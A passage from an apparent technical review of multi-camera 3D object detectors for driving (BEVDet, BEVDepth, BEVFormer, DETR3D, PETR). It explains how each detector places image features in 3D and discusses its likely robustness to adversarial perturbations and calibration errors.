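| BEVDet-Base | Swin-Base | 1600 × 640 | 0.4 m | 39.3 | 47.2 |

The grid extends 51.2 metres from the car in each direction and has 128 × 128 cells at the coarser setting and 256 × 256 at the finer one. Depths run from 1 to 60 metres, spaced at 1.25 times the cell width, which is 1 metre for the coarser grid.

The smaller versions work with little image detail. At test time, BEVDet-Tiny shrinks each image to 48% of its size and crops off the top 176 of the remaining 432 rows. The person who appeared 54 pixels high at 40 metres in the FCOS3D example is then 26 pixels high. Each feature location covers 16 × 16 pixels, so the person spans less than two rows of features. Each camera has 44 × 16 feature locations, so lifting turns the six images into about 250,000 weighted points.

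These points are sparser farther from the camera because the rays spread out. For the camera in that example, rays from neighbouring feature columns are about 0.26 metres apart at a depth of 10 metres and 1.05 metres apart at 40 metres, which is wider than a grid cell. A distant car may therefore depend on only two or three feature columns, and the BEV encoder has to fill the gaps between them.

BEVDet-Tiny locates objects more accurately than a plain FCOS3D, with a translation error of 0.69 metres against 0.81, although its input has an eighth as many pixels. It also has a lower velocity error, at 0.91 metres per second against 1.32. Its attribute error is higher, at 0.25 against 0.17. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because attributes depend on appearance, which is easier to judge in the image than from above.

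Enlarging the input from 704 × 256 to 1408 × 512 raised BEVDet's mAP from 31.5 to 36.0 on the finer grid. Halving the grid's cell width at the smaller input size added only 0.3 points of mAP but reduced the translation error from 0.69 to 0.65 metres.

BEVDet was also designed for speed. BEVDet-Tiny processes 15.6 sets of six images per second, compared with 1.7 for FCOS3D. Part of this speed comes from a faster way of summing the points in each cell, which cut the running time from 137 to 64 milliseconds. This summing method computes in advance which points belong to which cell, so the camera calibration must stay fixed. It also drops any points beyond the first 300 in a cell, with a negligible effect on accuracy.

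### Augmentation in the image and on the grid

With data processing similar to FCOS3D's, BEVDet overfitted badly. Its mAP on the validation set peaked at 23.0 in the fourth of 20 training epochs (passes through the training data) and then fell to 17.4. One cause is that every six images produce one grid, so the BEV encoder trains on a sixth as many examples as the image encoder.

Huang and colleagues first tried randomly flipping, scaling, cropping and rotating the images. To keep the features in line with the true boxes, the lifting step has to undo each of these changes. If the matrix A describes the change and K holds the camera's intrinsic parameters, a pixel **p** moves to **p**′ = A**p**, and its 3D position at depth d is

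$$K^{-1}\big(A^{-1}\mathbf{p}'\,d\big) = K^{-1}(\mathbf{p}\,d)$$

which is where it was before. The image encoder sees a different picture, but the BEV encoder still finds the objects in the same places and can go on memorising them.

They therefore added separate changes on the grid. They flip it, rotate it by up to 22.5 degrees and scale it by up to 5%, and move the true boxes accordingly. The table lists the best mAP during training, followed by the mAP after the last epoch, for BEVDet-Tiny with and without its BEV encoder:

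| Augmentation | With BEV encoder | Without BEV encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0, then 17.4 | 23.1, then 21.5 |
| Image only | 20.5, then 17.8 | 27.6, then 26.9 |
| Grid only | 26.2, then 23.6 | 25.3, then 22.4 |
| Both | 31.6, then 31.2 | 29.9, then 29.9 |

Image augmentation alone lowered the peak score with the BEV encoder and raised it without the encoder. The BEV encoder clearly helped only when the augmentations were combined. A published BEVDet score therefore reflects this training method as well as the architecture.

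BEVDet's training augmentations are all geometric. They may prepare the detector for a slightly tilted camera, but they don't include blur or colour shifts, and BEVDet fails when an attacker optimises these.

### Removing duplicate boxes

Ordinary non-maximum suppression works poorly for small objects seen from above. If BEVDet predicts the same pedestrian twice, as two boxes 0.6 metres wide with centres 0.8 metres apart, the boxes don't overlap, so suppression keeps both.

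Huang and colleagues' remedy, Scale-NMS, multiplies the size of each box by a factor for its class before measuring the overlap. With a made-up factor of 3, the two boxes become 1.8 metres wide and overlap by 38%, so a suitable threshold would remove the less confident one. Scale-NMS raised AP from 29.7 to 34.5 for pedestrians and from 42.5 to 50.0 for traffic cones, and overall mAP from 29.5 to 31.2. The team chose the factors by searching on the validation set, so the gains on that set may be slightly overstated.

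A disturbance that spreads evidence over adjacent cells could produce extra duplicate detections. Scale-NMS might remove some of them, but it couldn't remove a copy 10 metres farther along the ray.

### BEVDepth: laser measurements as training targets

Lift-Splat-Shoot and BEVDet are both trained without ground-truth depth. In *BEVDepth*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2022) examined the depths that such a detector learns and found them poor. The average error was about three times the true depth over all pixels on objects, and 38% of the true depth when only the best pixel on each object was counted. The detector had apparently learned useful depths for only part of each object, usually where the object meets the ground.

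To see how much this mattered, they replaced the learned depth weights in a simple lift-splat detector and measured its scores on the validation set:

| Depth weights | mAP | NDS | Translation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 28.2 | 32.7 | 0.77 m |
| Random, spread over many depths | 24.5 | 29.0 | 0.84 m |
| Random, all on one depth | 17.6 | 22.4 | 0.92 m |
| True depth from lidar | 47.0 | 51.5 | 0.39 m |

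Random weights that cover many depths lower mAP by only 3.7 points. Li and colleagues explain that some of each feature still reaches the correct cell, while the rest adds a lot of noise to other cells. When each feature goes to a single random depth, it usually misses the correct cell, and mAP falls much further.

Tampering with the depth weights could still do harm. Li and colleagues kept the random weights fixed during both training and testing, so the rest of the network could adapt to them. An attacker changes the weights after training, when the BEV encoder has already adapted to the usual pattern. The result with true depth is more informative because it shows how much accuracy the detector loses by putting features in the wrong cells.

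BEVDepth uses lidar to train the depth prediction, but needs only cameras once training is over. Each laser point P is first projected into the image:

$$P^{\text{img}} = K(RP + t)$$

where R and t convert lidar coordinates to camera coordinates. If several points fall on the same feature location, the nearest one supplies the target. For example, if one patch contains points at 18.2, 18.4 and 31.0 metres, the last probably belongs to something behind the object, and the target is 18.2. The depth bin containing that distance gets a target of 1 and every other bin gets 0. The loss is binary cross-entropy:

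$$L_{\text{depth}} = -\sum_d \big[t_d \log \alpha_d + (1-t_d)\log(1-\alpha_d)\big]$$

where t_d is the target for depth d. In the three-bin example, if the near depth is correct, the original probabilities give a loss of 0.69 and the swapped ones give 2.92. Training thus penalises the swap directly, whereas BEVDet's training would do so only if it made the final boxes worse. With this loss, the average depth error over object pixels fell from about 300% to 23%.

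BEVDepth also gives the depth network the camera's calibration, because an object of a given size in the image is farther away if the focal length is longer, and the cameras on nuScenes differ. It then adds a refinement module, a few convolutions that act on the lifted features before splatting and can move a misplaced feature along its ray. Convolutions that couldn't pass information between depths barely changed mAP, from 31.4 to 31.5. Convolutions along the depth axis raised it to 32.0, which supports Li and colleagues' explanation that the module helps by moving features to the correct depth.

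Together, the depth loss, calibration input and refinement module raised mAP from 28.2 to 32.2 and NDS from 32.7 to 36.7. The depth loss accounted for 2.2 points of the mAP gain. Xie and colleagues attribute BEVDepth's robustness advantage over BEVDet to more accurate depth, but the refinement module could also contribute by correcting features when the predicted depth is wrong.

In one small test, Li and colleagues trained detectors on images of 704 × 256 pixels, then tested them at 640 × 192 and 864 × 320. The detector with the depth loss lost much less accuracy than the one without it. This suggests that the depth loss reduces overfitting to one image size, but it is little evidence of robustness to adversarial changes to individual pixels.

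### BEVDet4D: adding an earlier grid

Images from a single moment contain little evidence of how fast objects are moving. *BEVDet4D* (Huang and Huang, 2022) adds this evidence by stacking the BEV grid from an earlier moment with the current one, so that later layers can compare the two.

The car has usually moved in the meantime. If it drives at 10 metres per second, a parked vehicle now 20 metres ahead was 30 metres ahead one second ago, so it appears at different places in the two grids although it hasn't moved. BEVDet4D therefore realigns the earlier grid:

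$$F'_{\text{prev}}(\mathbf{x}) = F_{\text{prev}}(M\mathbf{x})$$

M converts a position relative to the car now into one relative to the car at the earlier moment. For the parked vehicle, BEVDet4D looks up the feature at 30 metres in the earlier grid and places it at 20 metres in the current one. When the converted position falls between cells, BEVDet4D interpolates.

Huang and Huang added the components one at a time to BEVDet-Tiny:

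| Configuration | mAP | NDS | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame only | 31.2 | 39.2 | 0.909 |
| Earlier grid, not aligned | 29.6 | 37.6 | 1.544 |
| Aligned for the car's change of position | 32.1 | 39.3 | 1.186 |
| Predicting displacement instead of speed | 32.0 | 44.0 | 0.479 |
| Extra encoder and a larger velocity weight | 32.2 | 45.2 | 0.435 |
| Aligned for the car's rotation as well | 32.1 | 46.1 | 0.376 |
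| Varying the time gap during training | 34.0 | 48.1 | 0.328 |

Using the earlier grid without alignment makes the detector worse than using no earlier grid. The largest improvement in velocity estimates came from predicting how far an object had moved between the frames, which means the network does not need to account for the varying time gap. At test time the gap is about 1.25 seconds.

A faster version, which aligns the grid after splatting, reaches 33.8 mAP and 47.6 NDS. Of its 8.4-point gain in NDS over BEVDet-Tiny, 5.7 points come from lower velocity error and only 1.3 from higher mAP. BEVDet4D's NDS can therefore fall further than BEVDet's if a disturbance disrupts the comparison between frames, even when BEVDet4D still detects the same objects.

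An earlier frame can help a detector under attack by supplying undisturbed features, but if that frame was also disturbed, its errors carry over into the current prediction. Xie and colleagues left the earlier frame clean when they attacked BEVDet4D, so their results cover only the favourable case.

### Later detectors with the same lifting

Several later detectors also predict depth to place image features on a grid. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested some of these, including BEVerse, which handles several driving tasks at once, and SOLOFusion, which combines a long history of frames. Under simulated snow and darkness, large depth errors coincided with drastic drops in detection scores. Features placed in the wrong cells could have contributed to these drops, but snow and darkness also degrade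 the features themselves, and the correlation doesn't show how much each effect mattered.

*BEVNeXt* (2023) keeps the dense grid but treats the distortion of features during lifting as one of the main weaknesses of earlier designs. Its depth estimation includes a conditional random field, a model that adjusts each prediction based on its neighbours, and its decoder uses the image view again to refine the boxes. It scored 56.0 NDS on the validation set and 64.2 on the test set, higher than the object-query detectors in the paper's comparison, but it was less efficient.

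## DETR3D and BEVFormer: sampling image features at projected 3D points

BEVDet projects every image feature along its ray and uses predicted depths to place it in 3D. DETR3D works in the opposite direction, starting from a 3D position, calculating the corresponding pixel, and reading the image features there. This needs no depth estimate, because the pinhole equations give exactly one pixel for every point in front of a camera. BEVFormer reads features in a similar way but uses them to fill a BEV grid, so comparing it with DETR3D can help show how the grid affects robustness.

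### How an object query gathers evidence

DETR3D's backbone and feature pyramid turn each image into four feature maps, at 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64 of the image's resolution. The rest of the detector works on 900 object queries, each a vector of 256 numbers. Their starting values come from training and are the same for every scene. Six layers then update them, and each layer goes through the same steps:

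1. A small network decodes each query into a reference point, a guess at the centre of an object.
2. The camera matrices project this point into all six images.
3. The detector reads the features at the projected pixels, averages them and adds the result to the query.
4. Self-attention passes information between the queries.
5. Two more small networks predict a box and a class from each query.

In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the DETR3D team, the reference point of query i in layer ℓ is c = Φ(q), where Φ is the decoding network. The reading step is

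$$f_{\ell i} = \frac{\sum_k\sum_m \sigma_{\ell kmi}\,f_{\ell kmi}}{\sum_k\sum_m \sigma_{\ell kmi} + \eta}, \qquad q_{(\ell+1)i} = q_{\ell i} + f_{\ell i}$$

where f with all four subscripts is the feature from map k of camera m. The factor σ is 1 if the point falls inside that camera's image and 0 otherwise, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A projected point usually falls between feature locations, so DETR3D blends the four nearest ones by distance (bilinear interpolation). If it falls 36% of the way from a column with the value 1.0 to one with the value 2.0, the result is 1.36.

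This formula gives equal weight to every camera that sees the point. Because σ depends only on geometry, a camera covered in mud counts as much as a clean one. Attention is applied only afterwards, between queries. It lets disturbances spread in a way they cannot in FCOS3D, because a query that sampled corrupted features from the rear camera can influence a box in front of the car.

The queries sample the image features sparsely. At 1600 × 900 pixels, the finest feature maps of the six cameras have about 136,000 locations in total. A point normally falls in one or two images, and each reading uses four locations, so 900 queries read at most about 5% of these locations in one layer. Pixels elsewhere still affect the sampled features, because the backbone has already mixed information over wide areas.

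### One reference point in two cameras

Imagine two cameras with 1600-pixel-wide images and a focal length of 1,100 pixels. One faces straight ahead. The other is half a metre to its right and points 55 degrees to the right. A reference point 10 metres to the right of the front camera and 19 metres ahead of it appears near the right edge of one image and the left edge of the other. The table shows where DETR3D reads if the point moves:

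| Reference point | Column in front image | Column in right image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m right, 19 m ahead | 1,379 | 204 |
| Moved 1 m to the right | 1,437 | 262 |
| Moved 10% farther along the front camera's ray | 1,379 | 207 |

After the sideways move, the next layer reads about 58 pixels away in both images. That offset is seven columns on the finest map, where the sampled point may well fall on a different object, but less than one column on the coarsest. The coarse maps may therefore still supply features from the right object and help the layer correct the error.

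The move along the ray is larger, at 2.1 metres, but it barely changes the features the next layer samples. The point projects to exactly the same pixel in the front camera and shifts by only 3 pixels in the right camera, because the cameras are so close together. Outside the overlap, such a move doesn't change the sampled features at all. DETR3D therefore has to infer depth from the features, much as FCOS3D does. Wang and colleagues call their architecture robust to errors in depth estimation because it has no separate depth prediction. However, they report substantial position errors and say that depth remains a core difficulty.

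Suppose one feature channel is 2.0 in the front image and 1.6 in the right image, which DETR3D averages to 1.8. If mud reduces the front value to zero, the average falls to 0.8. In FCOS3D, the right camera's box would not change. DETR3D's combined signal is weaker, but still stronger than the signal from the muddy camera alone.

DETR3D's first-layer reference points come from queries that are the same for every scene, so a perturbation can't move them. It can only change the features that DETR3D samples for them. Those features then update the queries, so from the second layer on, a perturbation can also move the reference points. Later layers may correct the resulting error or add to it.

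### One-to-one matching

In FCOS3D, several neighbouring locations learn to predict the same object, and non-maximum suppression has to delete the duplicates. DETR3D avoids this by assigning each object to exactly one query during training. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the assignment π with the lowest total cost:

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[-\hat p_{\pi(j)}(c_j) + L_{\text{box}}\big(b_j, \hat b_{\pi(j)}\big)\Big]$$

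Here M is the number of real objects, p̂ is the probability that the query gives to the correct class, and L_box adds up the absolute errors in the box's numbers. (The formula printed in the paper applies the box term to "no object" entries, apparently by mistake.) Take two queries and two objects with these made-up costs:

| | Car | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Query A | −0.3 | 2.0 |
| Query B | −0.4 | 0.1 |

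The algorithm assigns query A to the car and query B to the pedestrian, for a total of −0.2. B fits the car slightly better, but swapping the two would raise the total to 1.6. The remaining queries have "no object" as their target, so training lowers the confidence of a query that duplicates another's box. DETR3D computes this loss after every layer but uses only the last layer's boxes at test time.

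DETR3D therefore doesn't need non-maximum suppression. But if a perturbation raises the confidence of a spare query next to a car that another query has already detected, the duplicate box stays in the output.

### What DETR3D's experiments show

Wang and colleagues scored the boxes from each of the six layers on the nuScenes validation set:

| Layer | mAP | NDS | Translation error |
|---|---|---|---|
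| 1 | 30.2 | 38.0 | 0.86 m |
| 2 | 33.5 | 41.0 | 0.79 m |
| 3 | 34.3 | 42.0 | 0.78 m |
| 6 | 34.6 | 42.5 | 0.77 m |

Most of the improvement comes from the second layer, the first that can choose where to read based on the scene.

Adding queries improved mAP only up to a point. Wang and colleagues report that mAP rose from 20.1 with 30 queries to 31.3 with 100 and 33.8 with 300, then stayed between 34.0 and 34.7 from 600 to 1,500. The low result with 30 queries is unsurprising because an average frame contains 27 vehicles and pedestrians. Replacing a ResNet-50 backbone with a ResNet-101 raised mAP from 30.2 to 34.6, a larger effect than increasing the number of queries from 300 to 900.

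Pre-training had a similar effect. Without FCOS3D's trained weights, DETR3D scored 30.3 mAP and 37.4 NDS, almost the same as a plain FCOS3D (29.9 mAP and 37.3 NDS). With them, it scored 34.6 mAP and 42.5 NDS. Much of DETR3D's usual lead over FCOS3D therefore comes from initializing its backbone with FCOS3D's weights.

DETR3D should have the clearest advantage when two cameras see the same object, since FCOS3D can't combine two partial views. To test this, Wang and colleagues selected the 18,147 validation boxes whose centres are visible to more than one camera, 9.7% of the total. The table compares DETR3D with FCOS3D on these boxes and on the whole set. For FCOS3D, "fine-tuned" means a second round of training with a larger depth weight, and for DETR3D it means pre-training with FCOS3D's weights.

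| Detector | mAP, all boxes | mAP, overlap | NDS, all boxes | NDS, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D, plain | 29.9 | 21.3 | 37.3 | 31.7 |
| DETR3D, plain | 30.3 | 23.1 | 37.4 | 35.6 |
| FCOS3D, fine-tuned | 32.1 | 22.9 | 39.3 | 32.9 |
| DETR3D, fine-tuned | 34.6 | 26.8 | 42.5 | 38.4 |

Both detectors do much worse where camera views overlap, because image borders often cut objects off there, but DETR3D's accuracy drops less. Between the fine-tuned versions, its lead grows from 2.5 to 3.9 points in mAP and from 3.2 to 5.5 in NDS. Of those 5.5 points, 2.0 come from mAP, 2.1 from better velocity estimates and 1.2 from better heading estimates. So combining views helps in the overlap, though the test used only undisturbed images.

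Wang and colleagues also compared DETR3D with a lidar detector run on predicted depth. They took a network already trained to predict depth and converted its depth maps for the six cameras into an artificial lidar scan for the detector. This scored only 4.8 mAP, against 30.3 for DETR3D without pre-training. They suggest that errors in the depth maps compound in the detector. But BEVDet also predicts depth, and its ResNet-50 version reaches 29.8 mAP, so the low score is weak evidence against depth prediction itself. It probably has more to do with training the depth network separately and keeping only one depth per pixel.

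Wang and colleagues recognised that reading a single point limits how much of the image a query can use. They proposed sampling several points per query and adding other sensors. Their project page also lists FUTR3D, which combines sensors, and MUTR3D, which tracks objects. BEVFormer applies the idea of sampling several points to the cells of a grid.

### BEVFormer: a query for every patch of ground

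In BEVFormer, each grid query corresponds to a fixed square of ground. The default grid has 200 × 200 cells, each 0.512 metres wide, and extends 51.2 metres from the car in each direction. BEVFormer therefore has 40,000 grid queries, compared with DETR3D's 900 object queries. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 30 cells.

A cell has a position on the ground but no height. Li and colleagues, the BEVFormer team, therefore place four reference points above one another in each cell, at heights between −5 and 3 metres, and project all four into the images. Around each projected point, the detector reads several nearby locations and combines them with learned weights. For one attention head, which is one of several parallel sets of weights, this is

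$$A(Q_p, P, F) = \sum_{s=1}^{4} a_s\,W F(P + \Delta_s), \qquad \sum_s a_s = 1$$

where Q_p is the query of cell p, P is a projected point, and F(P + Δ_s) is the image feature at an offset Δ_s from it. W is a learned matrix. BEVFormer computes both the offsets and the weights a_s from the query. It then adds up the results for the four heights and averages over the cameras that see the cell:

$$\text{SCA}(Q_p) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V}\sum_{j=1}^{4} A\big(Q_p, P_{ij}, F_i\big)$$

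V is the set of those cameras, P_ij is the projection of height j into camera i, and SCA stands for spatial cross-attention.

The reference points of a BEVFormer grid cell are fixed, whereas DETR3D's can move in every layer. A perturbation can still change where BEVFormer samples, because the sampling offsets depend on the query, which contains image features after the first layer. But the offsets are always relative to the same location on the ground. This may explain why repeated sampling matters less in BEVFormer than in DETR3D. With one encoder layer instead of six, BEVFormer reached 39.6 mAP, compared with 41.6 for the full version.

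Fixed sampling positions don't resolve depth. Suppose a camera is 1.5 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,100 pixels. Two cells straight ahead, at 20 and 40 metres, sample the same pixel for a point at camera height. At other heights they sample different pixels. For example, the road surface appears 83 pixels below the image centre for the nearer cell and 41 pixels below it for the farther one. A car at 20 metres also covers some of the pixels that the 40-metre cell samples. BEVFormer has to learn from the features which cell contains the car, and a perturbation that disrupts this could leave evidence of the car in several cells along the ray.

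Li and colleagues wanted a grid that didn't rely on predicted depth, which they consider too sensitive to error. To compare the two approaches, they put Lift-Splat-Shoot's lifting step into their detector and kept the backbone and detection head the same. This version scored 34.8 mAP and 39.7 NDS, against 37.5 and 44.8 for BEVFormer-S, which is BEVFormer without earlier frames. They compared accuracy only on clean images.

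Once the grid is complete, BEVFormer uses a second set of 900 object queries to sample features from it and predict the boxes, again without non-maximum suppression. DETR3D also uses object queries, but they sample features from the images.

### Earlier grids

BEVFormer also keeps the grid from the previous frame and shifts it to compensate for the car's own movement. Each cell then uses attention to read from both the current queries and the old grid, at offsets computed from the two together. The model reuses the new grid in the next frame, so the grid can contain traces of many earlier frames without the model storing them all.

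BEVDet4D performed worse than BEVDet when it used an earlier grid without this alignment. BEVFormer lost only 0.6 points of mAP without it, probably because its attention can sample a displaced feature from nearby cells. BEVDet4D instead combines each cell with the one at the same position in the earlier grid.

Using earlier frames raises BEVFormer's validation scores from 37.5 to 41.6 mAP and from 44.8 to 51.7 NDS. The velocity error falls from 0.80 to 0.39 metres per second, which accounts for 4.1 of the 6.9 points gained in NDS. Recall rises by more than 6 points for objects that are less than 40% visible, since a hidden object may have been visible in an earlier frame. An attack can exploit this memory if it also alters the earlier images, but otherwise the memory can hinder it.

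### When the calibration is wrong

Both detectors use camera calibration to find which pixels to sample. If a camera has moved slightly on its mount, they sample the wrong ones, even when the images are clean. Li and colleagues simulated this by adding random errors to the cameras' positions and directions. At their highest noise level, the errors had a standard deviation of 2 degrees around each axis and roughly 4.5 centimetres along each axis. With a focal length of 1,100 pixels, a sideways turn of 2 degrees shifts a point near the image centre by 38 pixels.

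| Version | Share of NDS lost |
|---|---|
| BEVFormer-S, reading only the projected points | 17.3% |
| BEVFormer-S | 15.2% |
| BEVFormer | 14.3% |
| BEVFormer, trained with calibration errors | 8.9% |

Reading nearby locations and using earlier frames each help a little, but training with calibration errors helps much more. A version that attends to whole images lost only 4.0%, although it started from a lower score. DETR3D wasn't part of this test. It also reads a single projected point per map, so it might behave like the version in the first row, but its reference points can move between layers, which may make up for some of the error.

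### How well the pair isolates the effect of a grid

Zhu and colleagues compare DETR3D and BEVFormer to test whether a BEV grid makes transformer-based detectors more vulnerable. They report that both models have a ResNet-101 backbone and were trained for 24 epochs with the same optimiser and learning rate. (The original DETR3D was trained for 12.) Training for both also included random changes of brightness and colour, unlike training for the convolutional detectors in the same study. This could favour both models over FCOS3D and BEVDet when colours or lighting change, but it doesn't affect the comparison between DETR3D and BEVFormer.

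Under attack, the image features of the two models change by similar amounts, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the difference in robustness must arise after the backbone, in BEVFormer's grid. The first part of this is reasonable. The second is less certain, because the grid isn't the only thing that differs after the backbone:

| | DETR3D | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 54 million | 60 million |
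| Input image | 1600 × 900 | Probably 1280 × 720 |
| Reading from images | One projected point per object query | Several locations around four heights per cell |
| Source of the final object features | Images | BEV grid |
| Earlier frames | None | Yes |
| mAP on clean images | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| NDS on clean images | 42.2 | 47.9 |

The image size for BEVFormer is inferred from Xie and colleagues, who list a BEVFormer-Small that takes 1280 × 720 images and has the same clean scores and parameter count as Zhu and colleagues' BEVFormer. If the two are the same model, DETR3D received 56% more pixels per image than BEVFormer.

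BEVFormer-S would be a fairer comparison for DETR3D because it uses no earlier frames. The variant that reads only the projected points is even closer to DETR3D. It scored 35.1 mAP and 42.3 NDS in Li and colleagues' tests, compared with 34.6 and 42.5 for DETR3D. These nearly equal scores suggest that a grid alone adds little accuracy on clean images, and that much of BEVFormer-S's lead comes from sampling around each point. Attacking both this variant and DETR3D would separate the effect of the grid from the effects of wider sampling and earlier frames.

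Xie and colleagues test a larger BEVFormer without earlier frames, at the same image size as DETR3D. Its clean scores, 34.6 mAP and 41.3 NDS, are also close to DETR3D's. But they seem to have switched off the history in a model trained with it. Their BEVFormer-Small drops from 37.0 to 13.2 mAP without the history, far below what one would expect from a detector trained on single frames. The larger model loses much less accuracy, but it too may be weaker under attack than a BEVFormer-S trained without earlier grids.

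## PETR: attention over image features that carry 3D positions

DETR3D and BEVFormer project 3D points into the images to select features. PETR, short for position embedding transformation, instead attaches 3D positions to the image features, so each object query can attend to every location in all six images. Liu and colleagues objected to DETR3D's sampling because an inaccurate reference point can land outside the object, a query reads only the features at that point, and the repeated projection makes the detector harder to deploy.

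### From a camera ray to a position embedding

PETR places 64 points along the ray of each feature location, at depths from about 1 to 61 metres, with wider gaps at longer range. For camera i, pixel (u, v) and depth d, the 3D point is

$$p = K_i^{-1}\,(u\,d,\; v\,d,\; d,\; 1)^T$$

K_i is a 4 × 4 matrix that combines the camera's intrinsic and extrinsic parameters, so the points from all six cameras share one coordinate system. BEVDet's lifting uses the same geometry, but PETR assigns no probabilities to the depths and keeps all 64 points.

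PETR then rescales the coordinates to lie between 0 and 1 within a region that extends 61.2 metres from the car in each horizontal direction and 10 metres up and down. For the pedestrian's pixel in the pinhole example, with the camera at the origin and facing forwards, three of the points might be:

| Depth | Position (right, ahead, up) | Rescaled position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.5, 10, −0.5 | 0.512, 0.582, 0.475 |
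| 20 m | 3, 20, −1 | 0.525, 0.663, 0.450 |
| 40 m | 6, 40, −2 | 0.549, 0.827, 0.400 |

The 64 points give 192 coordinates. A small network ψ, which consists of two 1 × 1 convolutions and processes each location separately, turns them into a position embedding e. PETR adds this to the image feature f at the same location:

$$e = \psi(p_1, \dots, p_{64}), \qquad k = f + e$$

PETR also applies the inverse sigmoid, ln(x/(1 − x)), to the coordinates before passing them to ψ. Yu, Shu and colleagues (2025) found in *Q-PETR* that this stretches values near the edges of the region to a magnitude of about 11.5.

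The embedding depends only on the camera calibration, so PETR can compute it in advance. It describes the whole ray but doesn't indicate which of the 64 points lies on a visible surface. A pedestrian at 20 metres and another at 40 metres would have the same embedding if they appeared at the same pixel. Like DETR3D, PETR must therefore infer depth from the image features.

Liu and colleagues tested different kinds of position information with a ResNet-50 backbone:

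| Position information | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|
| Position within the image | 6.9 | 20.8 |
| Position within the image and camera number | 8.9 | 22.4 |
| 3D embedding | 30.5 | 35.6 |
| All three | 30.9 | 35.9 |

The second row is surprising, because a pixel's position and its camera number almost determine its ray when the cameras are fixed to the car. The network evidently did not learn the geometry from these alone. Using the coordinates directly as the embedding, without ψ, gave 25.6 mAP. Replacing the 1 × 1 convolutions with 3 × 3 ones made training fail, which Liu and colleagues attribute to neighbouring positions being mixed. The spacing of the depths hardly mattered, and uniform spacing gave 30.8 mAP.

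### Queries from anchor points

Each object query starts from an anchor point, a 3D position that PETR learns in training and uses for every scene. A two-layer network converts the point into a query vector, and the detector predicts the object's position as an offset from the point. Learned anchor points gave 30.9 mAP, compared with 30.3 for a fixed 3D grid and 29.5 for a fixed grid on the ground. Without anchor points, training failed. Increasing the number of anchor points from 600 to 1,500 raised mAP by 0.9 points and NDS by 2.0.

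The decoder alternates between self-attention among the queries and cross-attention from the queries to the image features. Training matches each object to one query, as in DETR3D.

### One query and three image locations

In cross-attention, query q gives location j the score

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot W(f_j + e_j)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where W is a learned matrix and n is the length of the vectors. The softmax turns the scores into weights. According to the pseudo-code by Yu and colleagues, the values that enter the weighted sum come from the image features alone. The position embedding therefore affects how much a location counts, but not what it contributes.

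Take a query for a car that appears in both the front and the right camera, and a third location on a tree behind the vehicle. Their scores are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. The exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.65, which add up to 13.52, so the first weight is 7.39/13.52, or 0.547. Now suppose that a perturbation raises the tree's score by 0.5 and changes nothing else:

| Location | Value | Original score | Original weight | New score | New weight |
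|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, front camera | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.547 | 2.0 | 0.506 |
| Car, right camera | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.331 | 1.5 | 0.307 |
| Tree, rear camera | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.122 | 1.0 | 0.186 |

The output falls from 1.50 to 1.32, although the features on the car are the same as before. For a small change in the score of location k, the output o changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_k} = a_k\,(v_k - o)$$

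where a_k is the location's weight and v_k its value. A location therefore has the most influence if it already holds some weight and its value differs a lot from the current output.

A real query attends to far more than three locations. Six images of 1408 × 512 pixels give 16,896 locations at one sixteenth of the resolution. If one location's score is 12 higher than the others, which are all equal, the others together get 9% of the attention weight. If the lead shrinks to 10, they get 43%. A perturbation that slightly raises thousands of background scores could dilute the evidence for an object, even if each background location has little effect on its own.

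An experiment by Yu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much dilution PETR tolerates. They rounded the attention scores to 8 bits and limited how far any score could fall below the highest one, raising lower scores to that limit. mAP stayed at 31.4 with a limit of 20, but fell to 29.3 with a limit of 10, 28.8 with 5, and 1.2 with 1. PETR can apparently tolerate a good deal of extra weight on the background, at least when the background features are undisturbed.

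### What a pixel change can reach

The score splits into an image term and a geometric term:

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot W f_j}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{q \cdot W e_j}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In the first decoder layer, the query comes only from the anchor points, so a pixel change affects the image term and the value but not the geometric term. From the second layer on, the query q also contains image features, so a pixel change can alter the geometric term through q even though the embedding e_j stays the same.

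This fixed embedding might stabilise attention. Yu and colleagues measured embedding values of up to about ±120, compared with ±3 for the image features, but this gap isn't good evidence that geometry dominates the scores, because W can shrink the embedding and the softmax ignores any part of the score that all locations share. Their results with 8-bit arithmetic suggest that the small image features matter. The embedding's wide range left only about seven distinct levels for the image features in the sum f + e, and mAP for the whole 8-bit detector fell from 31.4 to 13.8. Other rounding errors contributed to this drop, and rounding differs from changing pixels, so the result doesn't establish how stable attention is under attack.

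A disturbance in one image has fewer ways to affect a query in DETR3D than in PETR. In DETR3D, a changed tree in the rear image can affect the query for a car in front only through self-attention. In PETR, the tree's features enter that query's weighted sum directly, with a weight that may be tiny or substantial. But PETR can assign low attention scores to locations covered in mud, which DETR3D can't do because it weights cameras equally.

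These differences support opposite hypotheses about robustness. Dense attention could let a query use undisturbed evidence elsewhere, or it could give an attacker more places from which to disrupt the query. Liu and colleagues show an attention map for one truck in which the query attends strongly to the truck in both the front-left and back-left images. This fits the first hypothesis, but the images were clean. Attacks by Xie and colleagues cut the mAP of a VoVNet-based PETR from 40.4 to an average of 8.4 (on a smaller subset), but these scores don't show whether the drop came from changes to the attention weights or to the values.

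On clean images, PETR is somewhat more accurate than DETR3D. With the same backbone, image size and FCOS3D pre-training, it scored 37.0 mAP and 44.2 NDS on the validation set, against 34.9 and 43.4 for DETR3D. But PETR learns more slowly, and it trailed DETR3D for roughly the first 12 epochs. Liu and colleagues suspect that global attention takes longer than local sampling to learn how the image relates to 3D space.

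### PETRv2: a second frame and an embedding that depends on the image

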